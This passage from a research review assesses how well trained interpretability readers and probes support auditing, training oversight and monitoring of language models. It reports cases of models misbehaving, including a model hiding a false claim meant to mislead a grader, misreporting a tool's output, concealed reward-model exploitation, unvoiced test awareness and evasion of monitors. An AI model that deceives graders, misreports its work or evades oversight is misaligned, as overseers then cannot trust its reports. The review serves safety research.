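| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pretrained translator | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar known feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

The small Llama model explained itself better than the larger, more capable 70B model explained it. This is partly because different models represent the same information with different numbers, so the 70B model needs a translator between the two sets of activations. When Li and colleagues trained the translator in advance, the gap almost disappeared on new features and narrowed on the other tests. A model's privileged access to itself may therefore come largely from not needing a translation.

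Training a model to explain its own features also took little data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the full set, the small Llama model reached 71% of its final score on new features. Looking up the most similar labelled feature required about 32,000 labels per layer to match that score.

On activation patching, each model again did best on itself. Qwen predicted its own result exactly 64.0% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's result exactly 54.1% of the time. But Qwen still reached 59.9% when the researchers trained it without the patched activation. Most of its accuracy therefore came from learning how it tends to behave, and only a little from reading the activation.

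The hint test partly contradicts the main finding. Qwen exactly predicted the hint's effect on Llama's answer 33.1% of the time. Llama did so for its own answers 18.2% of the time, slightly less than the 21.0% it scored before training. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access helps only if the model is capable enough to give that kind of explanation. They also trained a separate explainer for each of the three types of explanation, so the study doesn't test whether learning one type helps with another.

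*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more demanding test of generalisation. It gives Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role that answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer has access to the whole conversation and the model's own activations, rather than just a few inserted ones. It was initially trained to predict the assistant's behaviour and to identify traits that a hidden instruction had given the assistant. The researchers then tested it on five other tasks, such as detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming problems. The scores are average areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

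| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

This is the best evidence so far that general training can prepare a model for new oversight questions. The larger models' low scores are consistent with privileged access, but these models also scored below the transcript reader, which had no such training, so something other than access to the weights may have held them back. The paper acknowledges that the observer might also have learned to predict behaviour from the conversation without detecting any hidden state. All the tests had yes-or-no answers, and the one on cheating had only 40 cases.

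The oracle scored 0.796, well above chance, so it generalised. However, giving the transcript to a capable model worked better and needed no special training, which is less encouraging for readers that depend on inserted activations.

### Where generalisation breaks down

Some readers interpret changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They trained it on 4,660 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a secret topic that appeared only after a trigger code. On 100 new versions, the adapter's answers to "What topic were you trained on?" averaged 4.76 out of 5. Asking each version 20 ordinary questions and guessing the topic from its replies scored 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger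 was an invisible character instead of a code.

Another adapter, trained on 8,760 versions, learned to state the headline behind a set of news stories. But each adapter had learned to answer a single fixed question and was "essentially useless" for the other task. Near-perfect results on new topics and new triggers therefore did not predict an adapter's failure on a related task. Goel and colleagues suspect that much more varied training would help.

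*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes this approach by training one adapter on models with several types of behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. The adapter can still fail on models that were fine-tuned differently. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) investigates its failure on models whose fine-tuning used larger adapters and left the last layers unchanged. An auditor may not know how a developer fine-tuned a model.

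Simple rewording of a question can also change a reader's score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it moved the scores of their question-answering readers by about 10% in either direction. One wording might ask why the assistant had given an answer, and another whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. These shifts are comparable to the Activation Oracle's seven-point lead on hidden instructions, though that result came from a different reader. Anyone with a new question would need to try several wordings, and would need known answers to tell which one worked.

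More preparation didn't always help either. In the same study, longer reinforcement learning for a verbaliser didn't reliably make it better at answering questions afterwards, and its supervised warm start alone sometimes did better. Training a reader to reproduce the text before an activation takes less compute and often matched the verbaliser. But on a test about hints in a model's written reasoning, readers trained this way on two or three million passages tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The order of training might explain this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the reader to answer questions only after it had finished training on text reproduction, whereas Karvonen and colleagues mixed the two tasks.

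### Failed tests and better measurements

Activation Oracles have done badly on some questions that matter for safety. In one test from *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a model changed its answer to suit the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning apart from honest reasoning. It also couldn't identify what was missing from an unsolvable logic puzzle. It did better on tasks closer to its training, such as predicting nearby text or choosing from a list of plausible reasons why a model had changed course.

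In an earlier version of the study, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), the researchers asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, and as a control they also asked without giving it activations. It answered more readily without the activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already knew the censored facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an oracle has read the activations when it could have known the answer anyway. The researchers blame the training data and methods for the failures and remain optimistic about the general approach.

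Bauer and colleagues showed that part of the problem was measurement. On a similar test for flattery, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it generally gave "yes" a higher score when flattery was present than when it was absent, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. To use those scores, a researcher has to decide how high a score counts as "yes", which normally takes some labelled examples. That brings back part of the work that asking a plain question was supposed to remove.

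They also found that oracles do better with more activations. When they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was still low, but it was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when given the full text.

Better training questions brought the largest single improvement. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be answerable from the activations from the first part, but hard to answer from that part's text alone. Training on these questions instead of the old ones raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435, a gain they call marginal.

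Training an oracle further on a particular question is not a reliable fallback, and it can do harm. Bauer and colleagues gave oracles further training on narrow tasks and never did better than a linear probe, so the probe is the better choice if labelled examples already exist. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuning an oracle on a concept could stop it from naming that concept in activations, even though the original oracle still could. The concept was still detectable inside the fine-tuned oracle, but the oracle failed to put it into words. According to a post about the study, the failing oracle was usually confident.

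### Plain questions, examples in the prompt and a decisive test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions asked in plain words, without examples. Readers can answer some new questions this way, but not reliably enough to replace a labelled test set. Some tests also used a small training set for each question, and in those tests probes did at least as well as readers.

Researchers have hardly tried putting a few labelled activations in the reader's prompt. They could show an oracle four activations that contain a concept and four that don't, then ask about a ninth. The examples might make the question clearer than any wording could, and might also correct the tendency to answer "no". But current readers have had little or no training in comparing labelled activations, so they might need some first.

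A decisive experiment would leave whole families of questions out of training. Researchers could build models with 40 hidden behaviours in eight families, such as flattery, deliberate failure and secret loyalties, using several fine-tuning recipes for each. They would train readers on two, four and then six families, and test them all on the two families that were never used for training. They would have to fix the wording, layers and tokens in advance, and use texts that don't reveal the behaviour. Each reader would also answer without activations, to show how much it could guess, and a capable model would answer from the transcript alone.

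The most useful comparison would be with probes trained on 8, 64 and 512 labelled examples of each new behaviour. If a reader with no examples matched the 512-example probe, using it would avoid collecting 512 examples for every new question. If it only matched the 8-example probe, it would avoid too little work to justify much training. The case for amortisation depends on whether training on more families increases the amount of work avoided, which could be tested by comparing the readers trained on two, four and six families.

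## Can an answer be trusted without a manual check?

A trained reader saves work only if people can use most of its answers without checking them. In the invented cost example, adding a $900 manual check to every answer moved the break-even point from the 51st question to the 506th. Errors are also hard to spot because trained readers confabulate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones.

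### False claims about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in the descriptions produced by Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and judged whether the text supported them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage never names. Most false claims were also related to the text but wrong in the details.

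Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details such as quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions mainly for themes and repeated claims.

Repetition can also help with oracles. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times in each case and kept only the answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% of those were right. But the filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, so it discarded more than half of the right answers. The filter also can't catch an error that an oracle makes every time. In one experiment from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems kept giving "10" and "12", even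 when the right answer was −8,369.

In Anthropic's tests, more training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models were trained with the standard method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. They slowed this growth by training descriptions to convey a distribution of possible activations instead of a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* presents other changes that reduce false claims, but also reports that long training can worsen results on some auditing tests.

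Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can be used to check individual claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a false claim should matter little, since it should contribute little to rebuilding the activation. On average, deleting a true claim did raise the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to establish whether any particular claim was true. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history.

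*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined the same weakness with explanations from 40 conversations. A scoring model had to pick the true explanation over eight alternatives. It always succeeded when the alternatives described other activations. The harder alternatives were fluent versions of the true explanation, each with one claim falsified. The paper summarises its main result as "identification without discrimination". Even so, users of these autoencoders rely mainly on reconstruction quality, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

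### Claims about the model's thinking

A reader can check a claim about a text against the text itself, but can't do the same for a claim that Claude suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their confabulation results don't cover claims of this kind. A description might correctly say that a passage is about exams, then wrongly add that the model thinks it is being examined. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the second statement as "riding free", because a good reconstruction may depend only on the first.

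Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about suspicion indirectly. They changed things that should affect whether Claude suspects a test, then looked for matching changes in the descriptions. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested. The results moved as they had predicted:

- They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. For ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4%, or two out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
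- Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they rewrote, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.
- Adding a direction for "being tested" to Claude's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

A realistic prompt changes the text as well as Claude's beliefs, so the first two results could also occur if the verbaliser recovered parts of the text and inferred from them whether Claude was being tested. The third result is better evidence that the verbaliser detects something in the activations, though it doesn't prove that this direction amounts to a belief. The method also missed obvious cases. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not include this suspicion.

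### Reading an activation or working out the answer

A reader can also answer by reconstructing the nearby text, relying on its training or following a cue in the question, without finding anything in the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a reader about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a high score on some popular tests doesn't mean a reader found anything beyond the input text. The tests used simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader with access to activations from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 out of 1, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that had only the text and the question. The team then trained another model to turn activations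 back into text. When Llama answered from this reconstructed text, it did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most types of question.

A better test uses facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, then tested whether LatentQA and Patchscopes could read the facts from Llama's activations on questions about those people. Both methods scored zero on every attribute when the names and attributes were all made up. In another version, the researchers trained Llama on realistic attributes that they had shuffled between people. The methods' answers then matched the original attributes, which fitted common associations with the names, better than the shuffled ones.

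The team also tried a reader that had the facts about the invented people and a target that lacked them. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but the LatentQA reader named the attributes correctly up to 45% of the time, so it was using facts it already had. Readers can do somewhat better than these results suggest. Karvonen and colleagues later trained an oracle that got about 14% of the facts right in a similar test.

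Another control keeps the tokens the same and changes the text before them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes maths problems in complete and incomplete versions, such as one that gives a swimming pool's length and width or only its area. The researchers took phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and asked an oracle whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In a related experiment, the researchers changed a mistake in a model's reasoning just before the model corrected itself. Whenever the oracle updated its explanation correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it had received.

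But oracles do read something from activations. When the same researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, an oracle detected the change before another language model could find any difference in the output. Bauer and colleagues' oracles also improved considerably on a test with identical tokens in different contexts.

It is less clear whether this ability gives oracles an advantage over reading the full transcript. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same tasks using the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as their oracle. They consider this early result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it holds up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

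*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation control for text reconstruction and include a run without activations. Other controls target narrower errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the last one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counts how often a secret word appears in descriptions of models that don't have that secret. These controls mostly require extra runs of the model that interprets the activations, so they add little human work to each question.

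*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model writes the text it can recover from the activation, without seeing any question. Another model then answers questions from that text alone, so a person can check whether an error came from the reading or the answering. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method beat the best question-answering reader by up to 17.1 percentage points on the gist of a text and 9.3 on details. It also invented patient names much less often when the activations came from clinical summaries. But the same language model supplied the training rewards and scored the main results. The method aims to recover what the target model read, so it can't show what that model concluded from it.

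### Comparing explanations with random networks

Other interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

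The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A good explanation should correctly answer a range of questions about a model, such as what the model would output if someone changed a certain activation. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that e predicts), over questions q drawn from μ

Here μ is the distribution of questions that matter to the researcher, and D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers can only test a sample of questions, so they should report a margin of error. Several explanations may also have the same error, in which case researchers can't use the evidence to choose between them.

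In the paper's example, a model copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components called A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components is correct. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidate circuits apart.

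To guard against false discoveries, researchers can run the same analysis on N copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (N + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the real network's score, and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Probes on random networks do well because much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the trained model with information in its input, the same mistake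 as crediting an oracle for reconstructing the text.

Some of these checks take at most one extra run of the model. The paper exempts exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

### Predicting decisions from hidden rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) judge interpretability tools by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a certain car. Each prompt gives ten facts, and the model follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and another third to give false explanations based on irrelevant facts. The rest were not trained to give explanations.

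For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten decisions and the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then used the proposed rule to predict 90 other decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
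| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model told the truth, asking it worked best. When it didn't, only gradients and RelP, a related method, gave a consistent improvement. Both estimate how strongly each fact affects the choice between yes and no. The logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate states into word scores, did not help, and neither did SAE features or circuit tracing.

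Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what is in the ten decisions, the explanation and the new case. A tool that adds none can't improve the best possible prediction.

An analysis of the scores suggests why most tools failed. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected which fact was being scored, such as price or colour, regardless of whether the model used it.

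Even RelP identified the relevant facts better than the exact thresholds in the rule, so its predictions improved only modestly. An AI agent then tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and gained only one or two points over RelP.

The models were small and the relevant facts were clearly labelled, so a real audit would probably be harder. The main comparison also did not include a trained reader. *Pando* still sets a useful standard, that a reader should improve on predictions made from the same decisions without any tool.

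### What each kind of method can miss

The strongest argument for mechanistic methods is that researchers can trace their results. A probe or SAE applies a simple calculation to an activation, so it is less able than a language model to produce an answer the activation doesn't support. An intervention can also show that an attribution graph is wrong. For example, Anthropic swapped Texas features for California ones, which tested a claim about what those features did more directly than a reconstruction score could.

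But a traceable result can still be wrong or unhelpful, as the random networks and *Pando* show, so mechanistic methods also need validation. Linear probes and SAEs may miss information that a model doesn't store as directions. A trained reader could in principle detect this information, but current readers describe what an activation contains at one point and can't explain how the model combines information across layers.

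A reader may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state the trigger even when a mechanistic method can detect it. They don't know how often this happens, and it didn't seem to prevent their own audits from working.

Fine-tuning can also give an oracle blind spots. In the clearest case from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, these blind spots cut the rate at which oracles named a model's secret word from 94% to 35%. So if an oracle doesn't mention a secret, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

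### Confirming a reader's suggestions

Researchers can use a reader to suggest an explanation and a slower method to test it, because the two have different weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported the output of a code tool. A user had asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with the tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

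The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and Claude later drew more on this answer than on the tool's output. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user. The graph did not settle what Claude intended.

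This approach can keep much of the saving. If only one answer in ten needs a $900 check, the reader in the earlier example becomes cheaper at the 56th question instead of the 506th. But researchers who check only alarming answers will miss cases where the reader wrongly reported nothing unusual. To estimate how often this happens, they would also need to check a random sample of the other answers.

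## What cheaper answers would change for oversight at scale

A researcher with a few hundred answers can check a random sample by hand. But a company that develops a frontier model has to examine the whole model before release, check training runs that generate billions of tokens, and monitor conversations with the public. A method that saves a lot of work in one of these settings can require too many resources in another.

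### Auditing, training and monitoring

Auditors who examine a finished model often don't know what they are looking for, so they ask many questions. They can keep the number of activations small by choosing which transcripts to study. Most of their work is therefore designing and checking each query (c).

Training runs produce far more text. Reinforcement learning rewards every high-scoring attempt at a task, including any that scored well by cheating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across training steps to spot bad habits as they develop and help decide whether to continue or change a run. New behaviour also raises new questions, so a method used during training needs both a low c and a low r, the cost of reading one activation.

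Monitoring deployed conversations involves a few fixed questions, such as whether an agent is exceeding its permissions. A developer can spend weeks preparing each question but must then ask it about every conversation, so r matters most.

The table compares the three using invented volumes. The last column shows how much text a natural language autoencoder would produce if it described every activation in the table, at about 500 tokens per description, the figure Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give.

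| Invented case | Questions | Activations | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 1,000 transcripts, 50 activations from each | 500 | 50,000 | 25 million |
| Training run with 1 million attempts, 10,000 activations from each | 50 | 10 billion | 5 trillion |
| One day of monitoring, 100 million conversations, 1,000 activations from each | 10 | 100 billion | 50 trillion |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets two requirements for interpretability tools used in "amplified oversight", which means helping people or AI judges assess a model's outputs, for example when deciding what to reward in training. The tools should use relatively few resources per data point, because developers have to apply them to so many data points. They should also cover a wide range of topics, because training does, and a narrow tool may not work on unfamiliar text.

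A probe takes little compute but detects only one concept. An autoencoder that describes activations in text can cover almost any topic, but it needs hundreds of tokens for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes closer to combining low compute with broad coverage. For activations of 4,096 numbers, an encoder with 32,768 features takes about 270 million operations per token, less than 2% of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the token. But no feature list is complete, and someone still has to interpret the active features.

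Another candidate is the J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026. It uses gradients averaged over many tokens to show which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The method groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding groups that give poor results. All this happens in advance, so reading an activation takes only one linear calculation at each layer. In early tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than two similar methods at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its output is individual words, which are less clear than a sentence for describing, for example, a model's suspicion that its user is lying.

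Using a tool in training can also make it less useful for auditing. If a reader's answers determine which attempts get rewarded, the model may learn to behave well or to misbehave in ways the reader doesn't detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends auditing with different techniques from those used in training. A developer who wants trained readers for both may have to pay for two. The same tool can generally be used for both auditing and monitoring, because neither normally trains the model to evade it.

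### The price of a trained reader

Training a reader for a medium-sized open model is fairly cheap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B with reinforcement learning for 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics cards, or 576 GPU-hours. This raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1,728, excluding the supervised warm start. That is less than two of the $900 manual checks in the earlier invented example. The Activation Oracle for the much smaller Qwen3-8B took only about 10 GPU-hours.

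Frontier models are much larger, and the researchers warn that training an autoencoder for one may take a prohibitive amount of time and computing. Auditors who don't know which layer works best may also need to train several autoencoders. In one of the researchers' experiments, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed a secret that one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

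Running the reader is a much bigger obstacle. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. If the reader is the same size as the original model, this takes roughly 500 times the computing the model used to process the transcript. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each description takes about 500 × 16 billion = 8 trillion operations, about a billion times the roughly 8,000 that a probe takes.

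Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to read every token of a production training run. Anthropic's audits often involve longer transcripts. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also rules out using these autoencoders for large-scale monitoring during training, though Anthropic is working to make them cheaper.

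Methods that answer questions about activations generate less text than methods that describe them. If a question and its answer take 20 tokens together, an Activation Oracle the same size as the original model uses about 20 times as much computation per activation as the model itself. But each new question requires another run, while an autoencoder writes one description that another language model can search for many things. At these lengths, asking 25 questions about an activation takes as much computation as describing it once.

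Sampling makes an audit practical for either kind of reader. In their study of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read only 50 tokens per transcript. This takes about 25,000 tokens of descriptions, compared with 5 million for reading a whole 10,000-token transcript.

The drawback is that a random sample can easily miss a short passage. If the sign of a problem covers a fraction f of the tokens, the chance that a sample of 50 includes any of it is

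1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response are relevant, f is 0.005 and the chance is only 22%. Something similar happened in the blackmail evaluation, where Claude's responses mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion appeared in a small part of them. Sampling was only part of the problem, since the descriptions of neighbouring tokens also missed the suspicion.

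Sampling also makes the rates hard to interpret on their own. One description was enough to flag a transcript, so reading 200 tokens would probably have flagged more transcripts, and some of the extra flags could have been false alarms. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believed it was in a test 20% of the time. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

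Instead of sampling tokens at random, a developer could run a probe on every token and send only the highest-scoring ones to a reader. This would be more efficient for known concerns, but the probe would not help find problems that nobody had thought to look for.

### An audit with a planted secret

The clearest evidence that readers can help auditors comes from a model with a hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks and colleagues made it from Claude Haiku 3.5, which they first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing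 so.

An auditor can discover many of the odd behaviours by talking to the model. It is harder to find their common cause, which is that the model has learned about supposed flaws in reward models and exploits them.

Bricken and colleagues later gave this task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE might therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating documents. Such a tool would help little if misalignment came from very rare documents, or from no particular documents at all.

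Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task in 2026 under a harder condition. They trained an SAE and an autoencoder only on generic text, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original experiment. The auditor could question the model, and in some runs it could also use the SAE or the autoencoder, or search the training data.

According to Anthropic, agents that had the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". They mentioned these biases most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for individual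 preferences, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

The autoencoder started as a copy of the model trained on the synthetic documents, though it was never trained on them itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder's own training brought out this hidden knowledge. The advantage this gives the auditor is realistic, because a company auditing its own model would also start from a copy.

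Some of the researchers' choices favoured the autoencoder. They trained it at the layer where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias, which auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to do. They also changed the grading rules, which had given too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand to adjust the rules before applying them to every run.

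A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but agents can run an audit many times. If runs were independent, ten of them would give a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 3%, the chance would be 26%. However, eight or nine of the ten reports would typically be wrong, and someone would need to work out which were right without already knowing the answer. Cheaper investigations are therefore most useful when the resulting explanations are easy to test.

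A simpler tool can also work better than one that reads a model's internals. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The autoencoder didn't help these agents and slightly distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder improved their success rate, but it never helped agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

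### Audits of released models

Anthropic has used autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The effort is easier to justify in an audit because researchers can read a few suspicious transcripts closely.

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Nothing it wrote explained this line. The autoencoder's descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. An attentive reviewer could have caught the false statement by reading the code, without access to activations. The descriptions added a possible motive, which could help a developer judge whether the model made a mistake or was trying to deceive the grader.

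The audits also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested more often than it said. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of transcripts showed signs of this suspicion, although Claude never wrote about it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, descriptions showed signs of it on 26% of problems. Anthropic found such signs in less than 1% of conversations from users who had agreed to let it train on their data.

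A developer can use this information to decide which evaluations to trust or make more realistic, but it doesn't show how a model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. Anthropic tested this more directly in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment described earlier, which required no trained reader. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that subtracting the direction for test awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Once auditors know which concept matters, a simple method may take fewer resources and be more useful.

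Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study of models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was testing. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable evaluations, which surprised the researchers. Models with better evaluation scores still tended to behave better in real use. So if models often suspect they are being tested, that is a reason to investigate the evaluation further, but not necessarily to discard its results.

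Deciding that a model is safe to release requires much stronger evidence than finding one fault. A clean result can justify release only if the method rarely misses a serious problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described interpretability in 2025 as very far from providing the confidence needed for this decision. The planted-secret experiment suggests the same, since even the agents with an autoencoder missed the root cause in at least 85% of runs.

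If questions about a model took much less work to answer, more people could take part in audits. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model's behaviour and instruct corrections without knowing how AI systems work internally. A doctor, for example, might ask which symptoms led a model to a diagnosis. Many more questions would then come from people who could judge the medical reasoning but couldn't check whether the system had interpreted the model's activations correctly, so they would depend more on the system having a low error rate.

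### Probes for live traffic

Probes are the natural choice for monitoring live traffic because they reuse computation the main model has already done. By its middle layers, the model has turned the text into activations that represent the text's meaning, and a probe only has to read them. A separate language model would have to process the same text from the beginning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends starting with limited monitors that use little compute and sending possible problems to slower, more reliable ones.

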